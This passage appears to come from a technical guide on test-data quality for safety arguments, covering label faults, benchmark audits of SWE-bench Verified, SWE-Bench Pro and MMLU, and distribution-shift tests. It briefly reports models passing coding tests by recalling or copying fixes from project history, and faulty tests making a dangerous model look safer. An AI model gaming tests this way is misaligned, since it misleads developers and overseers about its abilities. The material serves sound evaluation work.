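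| Of the 100 mislabelled items, the component is wrong on | Apparent errors (200 are real) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 (independent faults) | about 300 |
| 37 | 226 |
| 50 | 200 |
| 100 (shared faults) | 100 |

The figure of 37 comes from ImageNet. According to Guo, a ResNet-50's answer differs from the original label on about a quarter of the images, and 28% of those images, or about 7% of the whole dataset, are mislabelled. Since 11.1% of all labels are wrong, the network's answer must match the wrong label on the other 4%, which is roughly 37% of the mislabelled images. Such matches would rarely happen by chance with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the wrong labels and wrong answers evidently have common causes.

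In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody and Huang (2023) simulate an extreme case in which a classifier that does no better than a coin toss is scored against labels of which 30% are wrong. If the classifier is also wrong on every mislabelled item, and both classes are equally common, it appears to be right 80% of the time. If its errors were independent of the label faults, it would appear to be right 50% of the time, which is its true accuracy.

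If the faults are independent, the developer can reverse the formula and estimate the true rate as (m − η) / (1 − 2η), where m is the measured rate. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, assume independence and calculate how many test items with unreliable labels are needed to match one item with a perfect label. In the example above, comparing the variances gives about 1.5 items.

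This correction is dangerous in a safety argument. If the faults are shared, a component with a true error rate of 0.002 has a measured rate of 0.001, which the formula corrects to zero. Lam and Stork also derive upper and lower bounds for the case without independence, and a developer who can't demonstrate independence has to use an upper bound.

### What label faults do to rankings

Northcutt and colleagues used confident learning to flag suspected label faults in ten test sets. Workers checked every flagged item in eight of the sets and a random sample of flagged items in the two largest. In QuickDraw, which has 50 million sketches, they confirmed faults in 1,870 of the 2,500 sampled items, from which the researchers estimated over 5 million faults in the whole set. The estimated fault rates ranged from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 10.1% for QuickDraw. The well-known 3.3%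 is the unweighted average of the ten rates, and it is a lower limit because it leaves out faults among unflagged items.

Removing the faulty items left the rankings of 34 ImageNet models and 13 CIFAR-10 models largely unchanged. The order reversed only on the mislabelled images for which reviewers had agreed on a new label. On these images, NASNet ranked first of the 34 ImageNet models by the original labels but 29th by the corrected ones, while ResNet-18 rose from last to first. These images make up about 3% of the collection, too few to change the overall order.

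The formula for independent faults helps explain why rankings can stay the same despite label faults. Such faults raise every component's measured error rate but keep the order, since a higher true rate always gives a higher measured one. Shared faults can reverse the order. Suppose 100 of 100,000 labels are wrong. Component A makes 200 errors, 80 of them on mislabelled items. Those 80 count as correct, while its correct answers on the other 20 mislabelled items count as errors, so it appears to make 120 + 20 = 140. Component B makes 180 errors, 10 of them on mislabelled items, and appears to make 170 + 90 = 260, so it looks much worse than A although it makes fewer errors.

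Later evidence is mixed. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that an earlier model failed to classify, and Guo reports that 32% of its images from ImageNet have no correct label. Rescoring the models against the objects that people found in these images moved none of the top ten by more than two places in the ranking.

Corrections had a larger effect on BIRD, a benchmark in which systems translate questions in plain language into database queries. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that correcting part of it significantly changed the ranking of 16 systems. On average, 16.4 of a system's answers changed from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong, so about a third of the changes were errors that the old labels had counted as correct. *SALUS* (2026) estimates that 37% of the labels in BIRD's development set are wrong, too many to reliably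 distinguish the top system from the next 20.

### Is the worst-case bound too pessimistic?

The bound may be too strict, because it assumes that the component fails on every mislabelled item, and no real component does. With 100 mislabelled items in 100,000, it assumes 100 hidden misses. If the component is wrong on only 37 of those items, as in the ImageNet calculation, the allowance could be 0.00037 instead of 0.001, and the component could miss 117 signs instead of 64 and still pass. The bound also counts every recorded miss as real, although some will be label faults. Both assumptions could make a good component fail the test.

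The objection is sound, but the figure of 37 comes from one network and one collection of photographs. The share could be close to 100 for half-hidden stop signs. A developer who wants a smaller allowance has to measure the share for the component under test.

One way to estimate the effect of the remaining label faults is to recheck all apparent failures and a random sample of apparent successes. When there are only two possible answers, every wrong label among the apparent successes hides an error, so the sample estimates how common hidden errors are, which the bound has to assume. The earlier example had 10,000 images and 380 disagreements between component and label. Of these disagreements, 140 were real errors, and another 60 errors were hidden among the 9,620 agreements. A random sample of 1,000 agreements would contain about six of the hidden errors. Scaling this up to all agreements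 gives 6 × 9.62 ≈ 58 hidden errors and a total of 140 + 58 = 198, close to the true 200. With six hidden errors in the sample, the 95% upper confidence limit for the error rate on this dataset is about 2.5%.

Li and colleagues similarly combine automatic labels with a random audit in which every item has a chance of selection. They use the audit to correct the bias of the automatic labels. In their experiment with coding agents, this method needed 896 ground-truth labels on average, compared with 3,045 when every session got one. However, it required 8,943 agent sessions instead of 3,045.

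For the stop-sign component, reviewers can also skip every image in which it reported a sign, because it can miss a sign only by reporting that there is none. Suppose the team chose its 100,000 images by place, and the component reports no sign in 700 of them. Of these, 90 have the label "stop sign" and 610 have the label "no stop sign". The 90 recorded misses exceed the worst-case limit of 64. Reviewers then check all 700 images and find that 70 of the 90 are real misses and that 25 of the 610 contain a sign that the annotators had overlooked. The component therefore missed 95 signs, well below the limit of about 148 for the slightly smaller number of images that really show a sign, so it passes. Two reviewers need about 26 hours in total for this check, compared with 340 for the random audit.

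As in other reviews, somebody should mix in other images and hide the component's answers from the reviewers. Signs that the reviewers also overlook still go uncounted, and the team has to repeat the review for every new version of the component. The team can do a random audit before the component exists, and the result holds for every version.

The worst-case bound is therefore a sensible default. If a component passes with fewer than 64 misses, the team doesn't need to determine which labels are wrong. If it misses between 64 and 149 signs, the careful recheck is worth the extra hours, provided the team wrote down the procedure before seeing the score.

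## Auditing test sets for language models and coding agents

Labels in language model tests are rarely as easy to check as a stop-sign label, where a reviewer can settle most doubts by looking at the photograph again. In a multiple-choice exam, the reference label is an entry in an answer key. A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs programs. Many different pieces of code can fix the same problem, so a test program runs the agent's code and checks what it does.

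An answer key can list the wrong option. A question can be so unclear that two answers are defensible but the key accepts only one. Even when the question and key are sound, the grading can be too literal. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* gives the example of a grader that rejects "4.00" because the key lists "4". In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a grader marked four models wrong for answering "1, 2, and 4" when the key gave "1, 2, 4".

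Some test programs are so strict that they reject correct solutions, for example because they require a function to have a particular name. Others accept wrong solutions because they barely check the requested feature. OpenAI also noted in 2024 that a badly configured software environment can make tests fail regardless of the solution.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. In each task, the model gets a report of a problem and the project's code from before a human programmer fixed it, and has to write its own fix. It isn't shown the tests that check this fix. Some of these tests failed before the programmer's fix and passed afterwards, while others check that everything else still works. The model solves the task only if all of them pass.

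OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks and removed the faulty ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a second review, which covered the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers examined each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The review found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

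| Main fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check for things the description leaves out | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% |

One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import get_annotation, a function that the original programmer happened to write but that is not in the task description. A working solution without a function of that name fails before the tests start. In another task, the tests check all three problems that the original change fixed in a mathematical function, but the description covers only one of them.

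Three experts had approved each of the 82 tasks, which make up 16.4% of the benchmark. But the audit covered only 138 tasks, all ones that o3 had trouble with, so it was bound to find mainly faults that lower scores. It would have missed any lax test that o3 passed every time.

### Test items in the training data

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from public projects, and developers train models on public code, so the tasks may already be in the training data. The usual first check for such leakage is to compare the test files with the training data, which outsiders can seldom access. OpenAI instead used GPT-5 to probe three other models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) for information about each task, giving it 15 turns per task. Another model judged how much task-specific information the answers contained, and researchers read the strongest cases.

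All three models could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced both, including the line numbers of the change, from a task's identifier alone. OpenAI published examples instead of a count, so it is unclear how many tasks are affected. A model that recites a fix has almost certainly seen it, but the method can miss models that learned something useful from a fix and cannot recite it.

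Leakage and strict tests make each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the software project Django, required a parameter called edit_only, which the description didn't ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the parameter had appeared in Django around version 4.1. A model that had never seen Django's release notes could have solved the stated problem and still failed the tests, so on such tasks the benchmark partly measures memory.

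### SWE-Bench Pro

In February, OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026, by which time the best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of a coding benchmark. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times by running the tests, inspecting the project's files and looking at how models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. This review put the number of broken tasks at 200, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers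 reviewed each task and formed their own opinion before seeing the program's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's figure of about 30% lies between the two.

Some tests were too strict. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports on a task from the OpenLibrary project whose description specifies one space but whose hidden test requires two.

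The two reviews differed most over lax tests. The engineers named these as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), while the agents did so for only 4.1% (about 30). One likely reason is that a lax test leaves few failed attempts to investigate. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the 30% figure is probably too low. In ImageNet, most of the estimated label faults were in images that the program had not flagged. Reviewing a random sample of the 445 tasks would have shown how much the filter missed.

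### How broken tests cap and distort a score

If the 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified were all impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. In February the best score was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months earlier. The models were running out of solvable tasks, which could make it look as if coding ability had nearly stopped improving.

Models can score above such a ceiling, as one did on SWE-Bench Pro. Excluding the 69 tasks with lax tests, the engineers counted 180 broken tasks, which would cap the score at 75.4%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 36 of the 180. It may have guessed the hidden detail from the surrounding code, remembered it, or copied the solution. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped the benchmark in June because some models had taken the solution from the project's recorded history, according to The Decoder.

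With strict and lax tests together, the distortion depends on how good the model is. If the tests reject a share r of correct solutions and accept a share w of wrong ones, a model that really solves a share a of the tasks will score

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w.

The company Datacurve measured how often SWE-Bench Pro's tests misgrade solutions, as VentureBeat reported in 2026. It drew 30 tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether the solutions worked. The tests had rejected 24% of the solutions judged correct and accepted 8.5% of those judged wrong.

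| Tasks really solved | Measured score |
|---|---|
| 20% | 22% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 60% | 49% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 100% | 76% |

Weak models look slightly better than they are, and strong models look much worse. The gap between any two models shrinks by about a third. These rates are rough because they come from only 30 tasks. Datacurve also sells its own benchmark, DeepSWE, for which it reported rates of 1.1% and 0.3%. The rates can't hold for every model, because the best score on SWE-Bench Pro is above 76%.

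*Auditing DeepSWE* (Kim, 2026) starts with the most basic check on a test program, which is to run the reference solution through it. The unmodified code should fail the same program. Both checks are easy and worth doing, but the task that requires get_annotation passes them because the reference solution contains the function. Auditors also need several correct solutions written in different ways to find tests that are too strict, and solutions with deliberate mistakes or missing parts to find tests that are too lax.

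### Wrong keys in MMLU

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reports an expert review of a subset, MMLU-Redux, and estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty. Virology was the worst subject, with faults in more than 57% of its reviewed questions and wrong answer keys in 30%.

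Reading every question takes experts in every subject. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tried a less laborious method in a preprint of 1 December 2026, described in EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and looked for questions on which all 12 chose the same answer and it differed from the key.

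Yue and Vance found 69 questions whose answer keys might be wrong. The key was wrong in 63 of these, and six remain unresolved. MMLU-Redux had already corrected 34 of the 63, and the other 29 were new. One question asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports an entertainment system made in China. According to the key, both fall. All 12 models answered that only net exports fall, which is correct because GDP counts what a country produces.

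The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63 cases. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts preferred a third answer for the other. Correcting the answer key for the 61 questions would raise each model's score by 1.1 percentage points but would not change the ranking of the 12 models, since they all gave the same answers to these questions.

The method also missed many wrong keys. MMLU-Redux had corrected the keys for 85 of the 5,406 questions, but the models unanimously opposed only 34 of the original keys. The other 51, or 60%, would have stayed in the benchmark. Adding the 29 new finds to the 85 gives at least 114 wrong keys, about 2.1% of the questions.

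### What agreement among models can show

Sixty-three out of 69 makes unanimous disagreement look close to proof, but the result depends heavily on the benchmark. Let f be the share of wrong keys, d the chance that all the models agree on another answer when the key is wrong, and s the chance that they all make the same mistake when the key is right. The share of disputed questions that really have a wrong key is then

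f·d / (f·d + (1 − f)·s).

With f = 2% and d = 40%, roughly the MMLU figures, 89% of the disputed keys are wrong if the models share a mistake on one sound question in 1,000, but only 29% are wrong if they share a mistake on one in 50. Shared mistakes are more common on hard questions, so the method works worst on the benchmarks that still challenge the best models.

Models share many mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared pairs of models on questions about images. When both models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, against about 27% when the researchers shuffled the questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight candidate answers to each question in several medical tests. On the hardest test, all eight agreed on 29% of the questions, and 79% of those answers were wrong. These wrong answers cover about 23%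 of the whole test, which is far too much for errors in the answer key to be the main cause.

Other audits fall in between. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, on which at least 36 of 37 models agreed on an answer other than the key's. Six of them were faulty. For 94 of the medical questions studied in *From Small to Large* (2026), none of the 12 models gave the key's answer and at least eight agreed on a different one. An audit found faults in 59 of these questions (63%).

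Looking for disagreement between the models and the answer key misses some faults. Models that learned a wrong key from their training data will give the same wrong answer. *Are We Done with MMLU?* treats answers that match wrong keys as possible evidence of memorisation. Lax code tests also go undetected, because every model passes them. The search also skips questions with wrong keys where the models give different answers, which are the ones that can change a ranking.

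Models can also disagree with a correct answer key because they share a habit. In *LLMs as a Jury*, four models gave the energy of a chemical reaction as 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the key gave the same quantity per gram. A person has to decide from the question's wording whether the models were wrong or the question was unclear, just as a person has to review the possible label errors that confident learning flags.

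*From Small to Large* describes a better design for the check. The auditor, a language model called Claude Opus 5.5, received 445 medical questions on which four leading models disagreed, 107 that all 12 models got wrong, and 60 drawn at random from those that all 12 got right. It saw the questions in mixed order, without the models' answers, and answered each one before judging the answer key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, re-examined all 136 suspected faults and upheld 125.

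The audit upheld 60 faults in questions on which the leading models disagreed. Only four were wrong keys, while 39 were ambiguous or flawed questions, 15 had an equally good alternative answer, and two had outdated keys. Removing all 125 faulty questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and left their ranking unchanged except for breaking one tie. Corrections can change rankings more than this. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) cites a benchmark on which revision moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest place to second. An auditor that is a language model may share the mistakes of the models it checks, so a team should have people review a random sample of its decisions, including the keys it accepted.

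### When a low score is the dangerous error

For the stop-sign component, the greater worry is a wrong label that hides a miss. For a test of dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems, the greater worry is a fault that marks a correct solution wrong, because the safety claim is that the model can't do something.

| Fault | Usual effect on the score | Test of a wanted ability | Test of a dangerous ability |
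|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong key or strict test | Too low | Model looks worse than it is | Model looks safer than it is |
| Lax test or leaked items | Too high | Model looks better than it is | Model looks more dangerous than it is |

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 50% of a set of hacking tasks. A new model actually solves 60% of them. If the tests that grade its solutions have the error rates that Datacurve found in SWE-Bench Pro, the model scores 49%, and the developer releases it without the safeguards.

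OpenAI connects faulty tests with safety because benchmark results feed into decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous abilities and deciding which safeguards a model needs. The company warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases. Outside OpenAI, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) added SWE-Bench Pro to its public dashboard partly to "ground AI safety discussions", according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

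The worst-case allowance for wrong labels also applies here, but in the opposite direction. A model's real success rate is at most its measured rate plus the share of tasks that it failed and whose tests may be faulty. If a model scores 40%, and half of its failures are on tasks with questionable tests, it may be able to solve as many as 70%. A developer who wants to claim that the model lacks the ability has to use 70%, or review the failures until the range is narrower. Reviewing only the failures is the right approach here because they include every success that was wrongly marked as a failure, although the same approach would bias the results in favor of a stop-sign component.

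Hard tests need this allowance most, since few people can check the answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the research organisation FutureHouse found wrong or misleading answers to about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology questions. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, which can take a specialist hours or days to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes the corrected version of 12 June, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

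### Do developers audit only the tests they do badly on?

OpenAI's July audit drew complaints about its timing. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), a Chinese news article, collects comments from people who noticed that OpenAI rejected SWE-Bench Pro just after a competing model, Grok 4.5, had overtaken GPT-5.5 on it. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI also released a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that week. OpenAI had something to gain from rejecting the benchmark, since in Artificial Analysis's tests, OpenAI's coding agent with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on others.

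The faults are real whatever OpenAI's motives. One test, for example, expects two spaces where the description asks for one. Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark weeks earlier for its own reasons, and in February OpenAI had abandoned SWE-bench Verified, which it had created.

The complaint is much stronger when it concerns which benchmarks a developer chooses to audit. A developer who audits only the benchmarks with disappointing results will publish scores that are too high on average, even if every audit is honest. The incentive is reversed for dangerous abilities, where a low score is convenient and the developer has little reason to look for the strict tests that may have caused it.

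Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every published benchmark score should come with an audit trail. The trail would record how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, any checks for leakage, and how much uncertainty remains. It would also include a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if one exists. For example, a model that passes 500 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro scores 68%. If 400 of those are among the 482 tasks that the engineers did not judge broken, its second score is 83%.

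Only OpenAI can currently calculate that second score from its audit, because it published the totals but not the label for each task. Ganhotra wants the same rule to apply to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on one of these, Expert-SWE, without saying what the tasks were or who had checked them.

An audit trail would let rivals challenge individual decisions and make a missing audit visible. It would not stop a developer from choosing when to audit. Preventing that would require the developer to fix the date and procedure before seeing any scores, and to include a random sample of tasks that the models passed. If published, detailed notes on hidden tests can end up in the next model's training data, but a list of task numbers and fault types reveals much less. If even the tasks are too dangerous to publish, an outside evaluator could hold the full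 record and confirm both scores.

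## Testing whether the test data still match the data in use

A test dataset reflects the roads, cameras and weather of the months when it was collected, but a car may use the component for ten years after that. The measured failure rate applies on the road only while the images the component receives in use resemble the test images, so someone has to keep comparing the two.

### Three kinds of difference

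Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of images, P(x), while the right answer y for any given image x stays the same. This happens, for example, if cars start to drive more at night. In medicine, a common cause is that hospitals use scanners from several manufacturers, according to the survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024).

The outcomes can also become more or less common, so that P(y) changes. This is called label shift, or prevalence shift. Suppose 10% of street images contained a stop sign when the test images were taken, and only 5% do now because towns have built roundabouts. If the remaining signs look the same as before, the miss rate stays the same, because it is calculated only from images that contain a sign, but the number of misses per 1,000 kilometres halves.

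Finally, the relation between image and answer, P(y | x), can change, which is known as concept drift. For example, a new rule might require drivers to obey the handheld stop signs of school-crossing guards. The street would look the same, but "no stop sign" would now be the wrong label for some of the photographs.

### What unlabelled images can reveal

Cars can send back millions of images, but without labels these are a sample of the inputs x only. A suitable test can still detect a change in the inputs if there are enough images.

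Detecting a change in the outcomes takes an assumption. Black-box shift detection, one of the methods compared in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), assumes that images with a given answer still look the same, so that P(x | y) is constant. Suppose the component detects 99.8% of stop signs and wrongly reports one in 1% of the other images. If it reports a sign in 5.9% of the images from use, the share of images that contain a sign is

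(0.059 − 0.01) / (0.998 − 0.01) ≈ 5%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption. If 10% of images still contain a sign but snow now makes the component miss half of them, it reports a sign in 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 5.9% of images, and the calculation again gives 5%. A sound component on roads with half as many signs would produce the same figures, so the calculation cannot separate the two cases.

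No test on unlabelled images can detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcome if the images themselves stay the same. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 20 artificial data streams from five families, in which only this relation changed. Tests on single features missed every change in four of the families. They succeeded in the fifth only because the program that generated the data had also rescaled the outcome column. Kernel and projection tests, which compare whole records, caught the changes in all five families, but those records included the outcome.

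*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) describes a method that uses unlabelled images to identify whether a shift is in prevalence, the inputs or both. It worked on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. The method's categories do not include a change in the relation between inputs and labels. People have to label new images to detect that kind of change.

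### Comparing one feature at a time

For a number such as brightness, engineers can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. At every brightness z, a program calculates the share of images in each set that are no brighter than z. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max |F_test(z) − F_use(z)|.

If the gap is widest at a brightness of 60, where the shares are 30% and 38%, D is 0.08. With 1,000 images in each sample, D is significant at the 5% level above about 0.061, and with 200 in each, above 0.136.

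The chi-squared test makes the same comparison for categories. It adds up (O − E)² / E over all categories in both sets, where O is the observed count and E is the count expected if both sets had the same proportions. If 200 of 1,000 test images and 250 of 1,000 images from use were taken at night, the sum is 7.2 and the p-value is 0.007. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution.

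With 20 features, the team has to divide the 5% by 20, as it does for bounds on many strata (the Bonferroni correction). Each p-value then has to be below 0.0025, and the difference in night images would no longer be statistically significant. Repeated tests need a similar correction, because a single test run every week at the 5% level produces two or three false alarms a year.

Single-feature tests also overlook changes in combinations, such as twice as many foggy nights with the same totals for night and for fog.

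### Comparing whole images

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many features at once. For images, these can be the same learned representations that help to find near-duplicates. A formula called a kernel gives every pair of images a similarity, which in the usual version falls from 1 towards 0 as their representations grow further apart. The squared discrepancy is

The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) equals the mean similarity within the test images plus the mean similarity within the images from use, minus twice the mean similarity between the two sets.

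If the average similarity between images is 0.60 within one set, 0.58 within the other and 0.55 across the two, the squared maximum mean discrepancy is 0.60 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.08. To test whether a difference this large could be due to chance, a program mixes the two sets, splits them again at random and recalculates the figure, perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is roughly the share of random splits that give 0.08 or more. If the images are video frames, the program should shuffle whole drives instead of single frames, because frames from the same drive are not independent.

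The exact calculation is slow. Two sets of 100,000 images contain about 20 billion pairs, so large comparisons use a sample or an approximation.

The other common approach is to train a classifier to tell the two sets apart, using half of each set for training and the other half for testing. If the classifier is right on 52% of 10,000 held-out images, half from each set, its accuracy is four standard deviations above guessing. The accuracy also measures how much the sets differ. Here, the share of images that the classifier assigns to "use" is 2 × 52% − 100% = 4 percentage points higher among the images from use than among the test images. This is a minimum, because a better classifier might find a larger difference. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) bases its measure of shift on the classifier's accuracy. An engineer can also look at the images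 that the classifier most confidently assigns to "use", which often makes the cause of the difference obvious.

The team's choice of what to compare matters as much as its choice of test. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies KS to a classifier's output scores and MMD to its internal representations. Monitoring the scores takes little computation, but they can stay the same while the images change. For example, a component that misses a new type of sign with high confidence produces the same scores as it does on an empty road.

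### How well the tests work

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) made the standard early comparison in *Failing Loudly*. They altered test images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs) in ten ways, including adding noise, rotating images and removing images from one class. They varied the strength of the changes and the share of images affected (10%, 50% or all), and repeated everything on five random splits. The table shows how often each test detected a change at the 5% significance level, using the best representation for KS and MMD.

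| Test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS on each of the image classifier's output probabilities, with Bonferroni correction | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on a compressed version of the image | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier trained to tell the sets apart | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The simple KS tests did best, which surprised the researchers. Subtle changes were hard to detect with any method. With 10,000 images, the KS tests detected all of the large changes but only 54% of the small ones, and 66% of the changes that affected a tenth of the images.

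Pullu and colleagues repeated part of this study, and their results were on average within three to five percentage points of the original figures. They then tried five tests on a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online shop, with an artificial outcome that they could change. The KS tests were useless because they raised an alarm at every point, both before and after the change. Some columns behaved like identification numbers, which always differ between the start of one table and the middle of another. Frame numbers and dates would have the same effect in driving data, so a team has to remove them before testing.

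An approximate version of MMD did best. The researchers set its threshold using a stretch of data without any change. When they changed between 5% and 10% of the outcomes, it raised an alarm in 80% of the affected segments and 3% of the others. When they changed less than 0.6%, none of the tests was reliable, even with about 2.75 million rows per segment. This matters for the stop-sign component because its failure-rate target is only 0.2%.

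### Why a p-value is not a safety measure

Suppose a team compares 100,000 test images with 100,000 images from use and finds that 20% of the test images and 20.5% of the images from use were taken at night. The difference is statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.005. Another team compares 200 images from each source and finds that 20% of the test images and 25% of the images from use were taken at night. This difference is not statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.23.

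The component in the earlier example misses 0.1% of signs by day and 0.6% at night. The half-point difference in the share of signs seen at night therefore adds 2.5 misses per 100,000 signs, while the five-point difference, if real, would add 25. The half-point difference is statistically significant but harmless, whereas the five-point difference could make the safety argument fail.

*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) gives two reasons why ordinary tests cannot show that two distributions match. A test may miss a difference because the sample is too small, and with enough data it will nearly always detect one, because no two real distributions are identical.

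Even a real and detectable difference may not affect the component. Rabanser and colleagues found that MNIST's own training and test images differ, with a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the digit 6 alone. The sixes in the training data lean slightly to the right. This did not affect the classifier to a worrying degree.

### Testing against a tolerable difference

Equivalence testing reverses the usual null hypothesis. The team sets a tolerable difference, assumes that the true difference is at least that large, and looks for evidence against that assumption. The simplest version uses two one-sided tests, one for each direction. At the 5% level, the datasets pass if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the tolerance. The table uses a tolerance of 2 percentage points for the difference in night shares.

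| Images on each side | Night shares | Significant difference? | 90% interval, in percentage points | Within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20% and 20.5% | Yes | 0.2 to 0.8 | Yes |
| 200 | 20% and 25% | No | −1.9 to 11.9 | Not shown |

If the true shares are both 20%, the team needs about 8,700 independent images on each side for a 90% chance of passing. If the 100,000 images are frames from 2,000 drives, each entirely by day or by night, they count as only 2,000 independent images. The interval in the first row then runs from −1.6 to 2.6, and the comparison no longer passes.

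The tolerance should depend on how much a shift in the data changes the failure rate. For this component, raising the share of night driving by 2 percentage points raises the failure rate by 0.01 percentage points, a twentieth of the target. If the component missed 5% of signs at night, the same shift would raise the failure rate by nearly half of the target, and the tolerance would have to be much tighter. For a numerical property such as brightness, the team can set a limit on the KS distance D, which *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025) uses to measure the size of a shift.

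A tolerance is harder to set for MMD, because a discrepancy of 0.08 has no obvious meaning in terms of missed signs. Liu and Gandy develop equivalence tests for MMD and suggest choosing the smallest tolerance at which the test would still pass closely matching distributions with a given probability. This is convenient, but it gives a smaller sample a wider tolerance, and a safety argument should not allow a larger discrepancy because there is less data. It would be better to change the mix of labelled test images until the failure rate reaches its limit, and measure the resulting MMD. This would still calibrate MMD only for the kind of change that the team has tried.

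*Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) also uses a tolerance but, as in a standard significance test, treats two datasets as close unless there is significant evidence that they differ by more than the tolerance. This is reasonable for an alarm in operation because it ignores trivial differences. It is too lenient as evidence in a safety argument, because a team with only 200 images would almost always pass.

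### The ImageNet replication

A team might hope to avoid these comparisons by repeating the original collection procedure. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) carefully tried this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They collected new photographs from the same website, uploaded in a similar period, and gave crowd workers nearly the same task as the makers of ImageNet had. At least ten workers judged whether each photograph showed the named object, and the share who said yes is its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues then chose 10,000 photographs so that their selection frequencies matched those of the original images.

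Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images. The model that had been best on the old images dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, so its error rate rose by a factor of about 1.6. The factor may be quite different for stop signs, but the same increase would turn 149 misses into about 240.

Random variation in drawing 10,000 images explains at most about one percentage point of the drop in accuracy. Years of tuning against the old images does not seem to explain the rest, because the newest models should then have lost the most accuracy, and they lost slightly less than older ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder. They also drew two other sets from the same pool of photographs and checked the labels in all three.

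| How they chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Highest selection frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 |
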